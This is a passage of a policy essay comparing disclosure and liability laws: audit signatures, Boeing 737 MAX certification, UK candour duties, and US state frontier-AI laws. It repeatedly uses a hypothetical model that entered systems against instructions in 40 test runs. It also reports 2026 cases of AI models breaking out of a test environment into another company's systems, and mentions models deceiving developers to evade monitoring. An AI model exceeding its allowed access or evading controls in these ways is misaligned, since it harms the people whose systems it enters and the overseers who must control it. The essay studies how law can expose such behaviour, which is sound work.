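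Evidence from the Netherlands is less encouraging. A 2014 study by Blay and colleagues detected no substantial change in audit quality after the country introduced a similar signature. In the United States, the audit regulator proposed a signature in 2009, but audit firms objected that it would expose partners to more lawsuits. The regulator eventually settled for requiring firms to name the partner on a separate online form, for audit reports issued from 31 January 2017.

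Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found that audit quality and fees both rose in the first year of the American rule. But they compared only the years before and after, so anything else that changed in 2017 could have caused the rise. Lauren Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, used two comparison groups to deal with this: companies that had already named the partner in their published annual meeting materials, and companies whose auditors signed shortly before the rule began.

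Much of the apparent improvement then disappeared. Eight of nine measures of audit quality showed no significant difference. The exception was that companies became quicker to recognise bad news than good news in their accounts, which is relevant to candour. But with nine independent tests, at least one would look significant by chance more than a third of the time. For the other eight, the data ruled out an effect larger than a third of a standard deviation, so a modest improvement remains possible. Investors also showed little interest in the names. *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) reports that early studies found no significant market reaction when the forms appeared.

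Chan Li worked on both the British and the American studies, so opposing views among the researchers are unlikely to explain the different results. The British partner signs the report that investors read, whereas the American partner's name appears on a form that the firm can file up to 35 days later. American partners also already faced personal sanctions from the regulator and the threat of private lawsuits, so being named may have added little. An AI company's signatory faces few personal consequences today, and in that respect is more like the British partner before 2009.

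PwC and Grant Thornton also argued that audit partners afraid of personal liability would order unnecessary procedures and consult more people than they needed to. Rice and colleagues' results would not lead us to expect this, but auditors have a reason to order more checks because they can be liable for failing to look. Lauren Cunningham and colleagues did find that fees rose by about 4% relative to companies that had already named the partner, though not relative to the other comparison group, and higher fees may reflect either more checking or a charge for the extra risk. Extra checking may waste money in an audit, but in AI, a rule that made the signatory order too many tests could be better than one that made her order too few.

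## The Boeing 737 MAX and laws that punish withholding information

Sarbanes-Oxley punishes executives for signing false statements. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, Congress allowed the regulator to fine aircraft makers for failing to disclose a danger, even if nobody signed a false statement and no aircraft has crashed.

A 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in all. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to raise its nose in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal tail. On each flight, a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots eventually lost control.

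### What Boeing told the regulator

The FAA authorises some of Boeing's employees to approve aircraft designs on its behalf, while Boeing continues to pay them. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the US transport department's inspector general.

Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres and let it move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds, with movements of up to 2.5 degrees. The inspector general found that Boeing sent the FAA no certification documents describing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, so Boeing had not hidden it from the whole agency. But key certification engineers and the officials who decided what training pilots needed, whose decisions depended on this information, said they did not know.

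A House of Representatives committee found clearer concealment in its September 2020 report. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test, and none of them told the FAA. In 2013 Boeing staff discussed presenting MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, because a new function might require more certification work and training. One of the authorised employees agreed to this.

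Like an AI signatory, these employees were supposed to protect the public from their own employer's mistakes. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing also had a lot of money at stake, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for the MAX.

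But Boeing had not examined everything that mattered. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots reacted when MCAS moved the tail, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could set it off. A false sensor reading also triggers several other warnings, so the pilots in the tests faced a much easier problem than the pilots who died. A disclosure law could not have made Boeing hand over results from a test it had not run.

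Disclosure also didn't guarantee action. After the first crash, the FAA knew what MCAS could do and estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash happened less than five months after the first.

### The trial of Mark Forkner

Mark Forkner was Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX and dealt with the FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed. In March 2016 he asked them to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, saying it operated only far outside normal flight. That November he saw MCAS come on at low speed in a simulator, and messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told the two of them. Prosecutors said that Forkner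 then kept his discovery from the FAA and, in January 2017, asked it again to let Boeing leave MCAS out.

Prosecutors charged him with wire fraud, not with withholding safety information as such. They therefore had to prove that he had schemed to cheat airlines out of money by concealing something that affected what they were buying. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change, that his message was about a simulator behaving erratically, and that he was a scapegoat. The judge dismissed two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts, and in March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him on the remaining four after less than two hours.

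Jurors don't give reasons for a verdict, so we can't tell whether they thought Forkner was honest or only that the prosecution had failed to prove fraud. To convict him, the prosecution had to prove a lot about one person's mind: what he understood from one simulator session, that he knew the officials were unaware of it, and that he wanted to deceive the airlines. In a large company, knowledge of a problem is spread among engineers, test pilots and managers, and each may honestly say they knew only part of it.

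The best evidence against Forkner was his frankest message. Other employees may conclude that they should stop writing such things down, which would make it harder for their colleagues to learn about a problem.

Boeing never stood trial. In January 2021 it accepted responsibility for two technical pilots' deception of the FAA and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, of which $243.6 million was a criminal penalty and most of the rest was compensation for airlines. A judge dismissed the case in November 2025 at the government's request, after Boeing and the government reached a new agreement. Boeing's former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million in 2022 to settle the SEC's claim that he had misled investors about the MAX's safety after the first crash, without admitting or denying it. His penalty therefore came under investor law for a public statement, not under aviation law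 for withholding information from the FAA.

### What American aircraft makers must now disclose

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires a company that holds or is applying for a certificate for a large airliner to give the FAA "safety critical information", even about work the FAA has delegated to the company. The company must explain the workings and possible failures of any system that can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. It must also disclose any failure that it "anticipates or has concluded" would be hazardous or catastrophic, any poor handling it relies on software to correct, and its safety assessments of the systems concerned.

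The FAA decides when and in what form the company must submit all this. The company must later report any new information or design change that would materially alter its submission. The FAA must also set several milestones during certification at which it checks whether changes have turned a familiar system into a novel one. If the Act had applied in 2016, these rules would almost certainly have covered the extension of MCAS to low speeds.

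Under this part of the Act, only the company can be liable for staying silent. If it knowingly breaks the disclosure rules, the FAA can fine it up to $1 million for each violation, taking into account how long it knew the information without disclosing it. An individual acting for the company is liable only for knowingly making a false statement about these matters. The FAA must then revoke that person's airline transport pilot certificate, if they have one, and can impose a civil penalty. Congress seems to have written this part with Forkner in mind, but it would not punish a technical pilot who said nothing.

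An older criminal law may fill part of that gap. It punishes people who conceal a material fact from the federal government by a "trick, scheme, or device", and courts generally require that there was a legal duty to disclose it. The 2020 Act places such a duty on the company, so a prosecutor would still have to connect that duty to a particular employee.

The maximum fine is also small compared with what Boeing had at stake. It equals what Boeing would have owed Southwest on a single aircraft, and Southwest had ordered well over 100. Fines for several violations would add up to more. The FAA can also refuse or revoke a certificate, which would cost a company far more than any fine, but this threat deters a company only if it believes the FAA might carry it out.

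The Act does reach some gaps that nobody has examined. Its clause on systems that act without the crew's command requires the company to describe how such a system can fail, whether or not anyone is worried about it, so somebody has to work that out. The company can still do this badly, as Boeing did when it tested MCAS without the other warnings. The clause on failures that the company "has concluded" would be catastrophic covers only what the company already believes, so a cautious manager could avoid the duty by not reaching a conclusion. An AI law modelled on the first clause could require a developer to report every case in which a model entered a system against instructions. The signatory would then have to disclose the 40 runs even if nobody had decided whether they were dangerous.

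The Act also tries to protect the employees who work on the FAA's behalf. They may talk directly to FAA staff, and the FAA approves their appointment. The FAA can personally fine a supervisor who interferes with their work, for example by threatening or berating them. Manufacturers' employees gained legal protection against retaliation for reporting safety violations, and manufacturers must have a confidential system for reporting hazards. That system resembles the protected reporting that pilots already had, but it doesn't give reporters the immunity from punishment that Danish law gives.

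### What has happened since 2020

The FAA does not seem to have announced any fine under the new disclosure clause. This might mean that manufacturers now tell the agency everything, that it can't detect what they leave out, or that it prefers to settle such cases privately. Without a count of undisclosed hazards, we can't tell which explanation is right.

A panel of experts set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the management of its authorised employees and so reduced the opportunities for interference. But it found that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. One allegation was that a Boeing employee had pressed an authorised colleague to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could deliver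 it on schedule, although the colleague had decided that it did not meet the standards. This alleged pressure came almost three years after the Act. However, the colleague apparently did object, and the FAA found out.

The disclosure of a defect in the MAX's engine anti-ice system looks like what Congress wanted. In August 2023 the FAA warned that leaving the system on for more than five minutes in dry air could overheat part of the engine housing, which might then break off. No such failure had happened in service. Boeing asked for a temporary exemption so that the FAA could certify the smaller MAX 7 before the company had a permanent fix, but withdrew the request in January 2024 after public criticism. Manufacturers already had to report many defects under older rules, though, so the Act may have made no difference to this disclosure.

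Boeing also said that employees' reports to its internal safety system rose by more than 500% in early 2024 compared with the year before. A panel covering an unused door had just blown out of a 737 MAX in flight, and the company was urging staff to speak up. The Act had been in force for three years by then, so the accident probably explains the rise better than the law does.

### Britain's duty to tell patients

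Britain also began by placing the duty on organisations. A public inquiry into appalling care at Stafford Hospital recommended in 2013 that staff who deliberately obstructed candour should face criminal penalties. A second review, led by the American doctor Donald Berwick, warned that fear is bad for safety. The government then imposed a duty of candour on health providers and left professional regulators to deal with individual staff.

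The duty has applied to NHS bodies in England since November 2014 and to other registered providers since April 2015. When a provider learns of an incident that has seriously harmed a patient, or could still do so, it must tell the patient or family as soon as reasonably practicable, apologise, and give a true account of everything it knows so far. It must also say what further enquiries it thinks appropriate and follow up in writing. A provider that fails to notify the patient properly commits a crime, but the maximum fine is only £2,500.

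The first prosecution came almost six years later, in September 2020, when a court fined University Hospitals Plymouth NHS Trust £1,600, plus costs, for not being open with the family of a 91-year-old woman who died after an endoscopy, and not apologising to them in time. Even with only one prosecution in six years, it is unlikely that nearly all hospitals obeyed. In 2023 the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about the NHS, reviewed 22 cases of avoidable death and criticised hospitals for failing to be honest with families. These were complaints serious enough for the ombudsman to uphold, so they can't show how common the problem is. Calculating a compliance rate would require a national count of incidents that should have triggered the duty, and there seems to be none.

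This duty exposes unexamined gaps only indirectly. It starts when the provider becomes aware of an incident, and the provider has to disclose only what it knows. The question about further enquiries helps, because a family can object if the answer is "none". But a hospital that never recognises that its care caused an injury doesn't have to tell anyone. Staff also judge how serious the harm was, which gives a worried manager a reason to grade it low.

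### The Hillsborough Law

Britain's Hillsborough Law Bill would make individuals criminally liable for withholding information. *Hillsborough Law Bill the headlines*, a summary by the health law firm Capsticks, calls this the first statutory duty of candour on individuals with criminal sanctions, and notes that the bill would cover NHS organisations.

The bill takes its name from a 1989 crush at Hillsborough football stadium that fatally injured 97 Liverpool fans. The police covered up their own mistakes and blamed the fans. In 2021 the trial of two retired officers and a former police solicitor, accused of altering officers' statements, collapsed because they had prepared the statements for a public inquiry that was not legally a court. As with Forkner, prosecutors had to charge alleged concealment under an offence designed for something else.

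The UK's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*, as the Commons sent it to the Lords in July 2026, would require public authorities and officials to be candid with inquiries, inquests and similar investigations. They would have to volunteer relevant information, point out whatever is particularly significant, and correct earlier errors that they discover. The duty to point out significant information would address a trick like BAE's in the Nimrod case, where the reports gave the number of open hazards but nobody mentioned it at the meeting.

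The maximum penalty for breaking this duty is two years in prison. A person who fails to come forward commits the offence only if they intend to impede the inquiry. Once the inquiry has directed them to help, recklessness is enough. This roughly means that they see a risk that their silence will impede the inquiry and unreasonably take that risk. The head of an authority must also take all reasonable steps to make sure the authority complies, and faces the same penalty for failing to do so.

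A separate offence, also with a maximum of two years, covers authorities and officials who mislead the public. The dishonesty must be significant or repeated, relate to a matter of significant public concern, and have caused harm or been capable of causing it. It can include concealment. A reasonable excuse is a defence. In committee, an MP worried that the harm requirement would obstruct prosecutions. The minister replied, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Fifth sitting)* (2025), that harm includes distress and that criminal sanctions should be kept for the most serious cases.

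Most objections to the bill so far have been about who and what it leaves out. The offence of misleading the public does not cover all MPs and peers, and a minister had to defend that choice in the Lords in February 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*, 2026). Public Law Project, a legal charity, welcomed the bill in its briefing *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026) but wanted the duty to cover ombudsman investigations. According to Vaz's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)*, the government has since said it plans to extend the duty to important ombudsman cases and to investigations of serious healthcare incidents.

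The longest dispute was over evidence from intelligence officers. Sky News' *Hillsborough Law delayed after backlash* (2026) reported that under an earlier draft, an officer could give evidence only with specific permission from the head of the service. The bill stalled in January 2026 when campaigners and MPs objected. In the July version, officers asked for secret information must hand it to the head of their service, who must pass it to the inquiry or apply for restrictions. This protects secrets, but it also makes an inquiry depend on the person with perhaps the most to lose from embarrassing information.

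Some critics oppose the whole idea. In *Don't name legislation after victims or tragedies as it ends in disaster* (2026), Andrew Gilligan, a former Downing Street adviser, called the bill a disaster and thought politicians were afraid to say so because of the families' suffering. He may be right that the subject discourages criticism, since the Commons vote was unanimous (Lawless, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, 2026), but the vote is little evidence either way about whether the law would work.

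Self-incrimination is a more serious difficulty. *Human rights and the proposal for a "Hillsborough Law"* (2024), by parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, has a separate section on it. Witnesses at statutory inquiries can already refuse to give answers that might incriminate them, and the bill makes the duty of candour subject to exceptions in other laws. If that right survives, the officials with the most to hide could often legally stay silent.

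The bill would also give some officials more to fear. It replaces the old offence of misconduct in public office with two new ones. Under the first, an official could go to prison for up to 14 years for intentionally or recklessly causing death or serious injury, or a significant risk of either, by breaching a duty to prevent it, if their conduct fell far below what one could reasonably expect. This is close to knowledge liability, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk. An official who knew about a danger and did nothing might therefore prefer to risk two years in prison for hiding that knowledge. The second new offence reduces this incentive, because it carries up to 10 years for seriously improper use of an office to gain a benefit, and the bill counts protecting one's reputation as a benefit.

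The candour duty applies mainly to facts that officials already have. It begins once there is an inquiry, usually after people have died, and doesn't require anyone to look for dangers beforehand. An inquiry may ask for more information, and officials must give all the help they reasonably can. The inquiry could therefore probably make an authority search its files, but it is less clear whether it could make the authority run a new test.

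Some private companies would have the same duty, including contractors whose work for a public authority had a significant impact on the public. If a hospital had bought the model with the password problem directly from its developer, and the model then broke into the hospital's network, an inquiry could probably demand the 40 runs from the company, but the duty would not help get them into the safety case before release.

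None of this is in force yet. The Lords debated the bill's principles on 1 September 2026, and Alton supported it and asked for "exemplary penalties" for outrageous conduct (*The Hillsborough Bill*, 2026). On 26 November, UK Parliament still listed the bill as being in the Lords. The current text was dated 21 October, so some details may have changed since July.

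## California's frontier AI laws: from a perjury clause to a good-faith defence

In 2024 California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have required a senior officer of each large AI company to vouch for its safety work every year under penalty of perjury. Officers would have risked up to four years in prison, though only for lying. Lawmakers removed the perjury clause before passing the bill, but the governor still vetoed the bill. The law that California enacted in 2025 fines the company and excuses false statements that were honest and reasonable.

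### What the officer would have sworn to

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, covered AI models that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to train. Its draft of 5 June 2024 required the developer to send a new state agency an "annual certification under penalty of perjury", "signed by the chief technology officer, or a more senior corporate officer".

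The officer would have certified that the company had complied with the bill. The document also had to describe the hazardous capabilities that the model had or might reasonably have, report the results of tests for them, and assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent harm even if everyone followed it. This last item resembles the "Risk Case" that Haddon-Cave wanted after the Nimrod accident, because the signatory has to write about what could go wrong. The 40 unexplained runs would belong there. An officer could still have answered too vaguely for a prosecutor to prove the answer false.

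A developer could avoid the annual certification by swearing that its model was too weak to be dangerous. If the developer was wrong but had acted in good faith, the draft excused the error, provided that the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied with the full rules. This small safe harbour, with its deadline, was similar to Denmark's.

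Under the draft, the exemption was unreasonable if the developer had failed to consider a foreseeable weakness in its tests. A weakness counted as foreseeable once a standards body or the developer of a comparable model had identified it, so a company could be faulted for a weakness it had never examined. The rule would have worked only if companies told each other about the weaknesses they found, but a company that feared liability might have kept them to itself.

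### The dispute about jail

Opponents of the bill warned AI developers that an honest mistake could put them in prison. Y Combinator, a startup investor, promoted the claim that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their software, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury", and nor are wrong predictions about a model's performance.

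Wiener was right about the law. To convict someone of perjury in California, a prosecutor must prove that they wilfully stated as true something they knew was false. An officer who honestly described the 40 runs would therefore not have committed perjury, whatever the model did later.

The opponents' better argument was that the clause would frighten officers. Some warned that an ambitious prosecutor could use it against a company, and an officer could lose years to a case even if a jury eventually acquitted them. An officer who believed Y Combinator's account might also have acted on it, whether or not it was accurate. But this fear wouldn't obviously have made anyone hide the 40 runs, because the safest response to a perjury clause is to claim less, and one way to claim less is to admit uncertainty.

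A more serious weakness is that the clause would rarely have led to a conviction. Prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even more rarely, because intent is hard to prove. Juries acquitted both HealthSouth's chief executive and Boeing's Mark Forkner in cases that depended on what one person knew. Like any rule that depends on what somebody knew, the clause would also have given the officer some reason not to ask questions.

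### The August amendments and the veto

Wiener amended the bill in mid-August 2024, after talks with AI companies and other critics. Calvin explains the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill. The certification became a "statement of compliance" addressed to the attorney general, and the amended bill created no new crime. An officer who lied in the statement would have faced only the existing law on false documents submitted to public agencies. Brookings describes that as civil liability and doubts that the change made much difference, because perjury convictions are so rare.

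Another amendment probably mattered more. Under the June draft, the attorney general could have sought a fine for any violation from 2026 onwards, even a harmless one. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeated violation, so the fine could have exceeded $10 million for even the cheapest model covered by the bill. The August version allowed these fines only for a violation that had caused injury, damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic had asked for this limit.

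The amended bill therefore came closer to outcome liability. If the company had falsely stated that the model respected its access limits in every test, the attorney general could have sought one of these large fines only after somebody had been harmed or was about to be. The company could have hidden the 40 runs and hoped that no harm would follow.

The text that the California Legislature passed at the end of August still required the chief technology officer or a more senior officer to sign the statement. The signatory now also had to describe how they had checked that the company complied, and list the materials they had reviewed, the tests that supported the statement and any outsiders they had relied on. Under this rule, QinetiQ's signatory in the Nimrod case would have had to disclose that he had read none of the reports, or lie about it.

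This requirement might have encouraged more candour than the threat of perjury, since a reviewer could see what the officer had not read. It would have been less useful against gaps nobody had examined. For those, the bill relied on the company's duty to take reasonable care. A court could have considered how rigorously the company had investigated its model's risks, which would have helped a company that ordered more tests. It could also have considered whether competitors' safety protocols were better, which might have excused a weakness the whole industry shared.

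Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost. The bill no longer contained the perjury clause by then, so the veto is little evidence of what he thought of personal liability. Because of the veto, no officer ever signed one of these statements, and we can't know how frank the statements would have been.

### What SB 53 punishes

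Newsom then asked a group of experts to propose a policy, and Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on their report. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in one of certain ways, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out on its own.

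No officer has to sign or certify anything under SB 53. In place of the sworn certificate, the law bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from the company for each violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to have to publish a framework.

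*SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection written just before the final votes, lists the good-faith defence among recent concessions to the bill's opponents. Under this defence, a statement does not break the rule if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Other concessions on the list include lowering the maximum fine from $10 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030.

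Although the penalty is much lighter than prison, the rule covers more statements than perjury would have. Perjury requires knowing that a statement is false, but under SB 53 a company can be liable for a statement its staff sincerely believed, if the belief was unreasonable. Suppose a company writes that its model can't carry out a cyberattack on its own, but nobody has run the usual tests. Even if its staff believed the claim, the company would struggle to show that the belief was reasonable. This gives it a reason to test the model before making the claim, although it could make a weaker claim instead.

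The defence should also protect a careful description of the 40 runs. Suppose the company reports the result, says that rewording the instructions removed the problem, and suggests that the model may now understand the instructions better. That guess could turn out to be wrong and still have been reasonable. The engineers' notes could defeat the defence only if the company claims more than they support, for example by calling the problem solved.

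Whether SB 53 applies to the password result is less clear. The company could argue that breaking into one system falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, so a false statement about it is not a statement about catastrophic risk. The company also would not have to report the 40 runs to the state as a "critical safety incident". Most such incidents involve actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of its model. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but this doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out the behaviour.

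### Who can see the reports, and who can speak up

Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts these reports from public-records requests, along with whistleblowers' reports and companies' assessments of the risks of using their models internally. Journalists therefore can't obtain them the way Danish journalists obtained pilots' reports in 1997. Developers can also amend a report as they learn more, so they don't have to understand an incident before reporting it.

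Denmark gave its pilots immunity as well as confidentiality, but SB 53 does not promise immunity. The Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to other state agencies and the federal government, and the law does not stop them from using a report against the company that wrote it. This matters in practice because federal regulators demanded documents about safety incidents from AI companies in 2026.

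SB 53 also protects employees who speak up, but only from their employer. An engineer who saw the company claim that its model had passed every access test could report the claim to the attorney general as misleading. She would need only reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law gives employees their first legal protection for correcting what their company says about its safety framework. Staff who work on the risk of critical incidents, probably including the signatory, can also report a danger when nobody has broken the law. That danger has to be specific, substantial and catastrophic, so an unexplained result in 40 runs would hardly qualify.

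The signatory therefore has to consider that one of her own engineers may contradict her. In Denmark, controllers may have reported more partly because the pilots involved had to report too. But Californian engineers are free to stay silent, and the protection for those who speak up has large gaps. It does not cover contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test their models, or outside firms that evaluate them. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, a hundredth of the maximum for a false statement. An employee who sues successfully can also recover legal fees, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), and this may worry a company more than the penalty.

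### Does the ban on false statements make companies say less?

When Newsom signed the law, some commentators objected to its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that can be fined for such statements can protect itself by not discussing the subject. The commentators thought the pressure to stay silent would be strongest for claims that most people find strange, because officials are most likely to call those misleading.

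Supporters of the law replied that this would be a good objection if the ban stood alone, but SB 53 also requires companies to publish a framework and a summary of their risk assessments, so they can't stay silent altogether. If companies have to publish something reasonably detailed, a penalty for false statements made in bad faith should make what they publish more accurate. The objectors answered that nobody has to give an interview or write a blog post, so companies still have an incentive to say less there. Companies already had other reasons to avoid the subject, but a new rule can add to them.

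Both sides seem to be right about different documents. The law limits what developers can leave out of the reports it requires, but less than the supporters' reply suggests, because it doesn't set how detailed those reports must be. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers must explain whether and how they assess catastrophic risks, but the bill does not prescribe what a good explanation contains. A company could summarise thousands of tests in one accurate paragraph that omits the 40 runs. The attorney general would then have to argue that the omission made the whole paragraph misleading.

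The ban has not silenced everybody. Anthropic published its figures on test awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2, and raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk, after the ban took effect. But Anthropic had supported SB 53, so it may be unusually willing to publish such things. A better test would compare what several companies wrote and said about catastrophic risk, including in interviews, before and after January 2026. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

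False statements might also go unnoticed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify what companies report, so the attorney general must depend on news stories, whistleblowers and suspicion. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, view SB 53 more favourably, as trusting companies to disclose evidence and empowering government to check it, but they also want California to strengthen the organisations that can evaluate models. Until it does, a company that hides a result like the 40 runs is more likely to be exposed by its own engineers than by the state.

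### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since passed laws modelled on California's. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026.

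Neither law requires an officer of the company to certify that a model is safe. New York's amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires large developers to name three people, but only as contacts for government questions. Illinois requires a signature from someone outside the company, an independent auditor whom large developers must hire every year from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds no such audit requirement in California or New York. The version that the Illinois Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the lead auditor to sign the report and certify its results.

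The Illinois auditor certifies whether the company followed its own framework and the law, not whether the model is safe, and a company could fully follow a weak framework. But the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, may see unredacted documents, and can't be paid according to the result. The Senate's text sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, whereas SB 1047 would have fined one who knowingly misrepresented the facts. The lack of a penalty may not matter much, since British audit partners seem to have become more candid when they began signing in their own names, without any extra civil liability.

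All three states hold a company liable on nearly the same grounds: making a materially false or misleading statement, failing to publish or report what the law requires, or breaking its own framework. In New York and Illinois the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's original limits were ten times as high, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

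New York also changed the wording of its rule. The original, as the National Law Review summarises it, banned companies from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents produced under the act. The amendment removed "knowingly" and added California's good-faith defence, so a company can now be liable for an honest but unreasonable claim. It also removed the explicit reference to omissions, the part that would most clearly have covered a safety case that left out the 40 runs.

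When New York's governor signed the original act, she wrote in a memo that a developer's incident report could describe the limits of what the developer knew if somebody else had modified the model (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Officials rarely invite developers to admit ignorance, but this invitation covers only models modified by others, and the amendment does not repeat it.

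New York and Illinois both exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but neither keeps them from the attorney general, who can sue. In Illinois, under the Senate's text, the company must send its report to the attorney general as well as to the emergency management agency. New York's new AI office must consider passing reports on to the attorney general. A company that reports an incident in either state should therefore assume that the attorney general will read the report. By contrast, NASA's reporting system for American pilots keeps reports from the enforcement authority.

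Illinois protects safety staff from retaliation in much the same way as California. New York dropped whistleblower protection from the final version of its law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A New York engineer who knows about the 40 runs would have to rely on the state's general employment law.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, offered companies something closer to immunity. A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill resembles Denmark's bargain, except that the company would get its protection by publishing documents, however little they revealed. A frank report could weaken that protection, because a plaintiff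 could cite it as evidence of recklessness.

### Federal proposals and the White House accord

Congress had passed none of the main federal proposals by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares three of them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and place their main duties on companies rather than on a named signatory.

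The three proposals differ more in what could get a company into trouble. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which would put the signatory in much the same position as Boeing's staff when they dealt with the FAA. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would impose outcome liability on the company by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. It seems to cover events like a break-in at a hospital.

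The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. They might see the password result themselves, in which case the signatory would gain little by leaving it out. For known gaps, this could work better than protecting disclosures, if the evaluators can see the raw results and have time to read them.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed the harshest penalties. Their bill would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Its effect on candour would depend on whether a prosecutor had to prove that the developer knew of the danger, as well as that the hacking happened. The prosecutor would need evidence like the signatory's paragraph about the 40 runs only if the bill required proof of that knowledge.

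The White House has relied on voluntary promises. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, to carry out an accord they signed with President Trump in September. Because the accord is voluntary, it creates no new legal penalty for false reports and doesn't legally protect companies that report frankly.

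Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. The first auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check. If the standards follow Sarbanes-Oxley, they could require a senior officer to certify those controls personally. They could instead require only that a safety team exist, which a company could satisfy without telling the auditors about the 40 runs.

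## What followed when AI companies disclosed incidents in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began searching its records for similar cases, and by the next day it had found three. Between July and October it published five accounts of its models' unintended actions. The reactions of police, regulators and lawyers give an early idea of what happens to AI developers that report bad news about themselves.

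### What Anthropic disclosed, and how long it took

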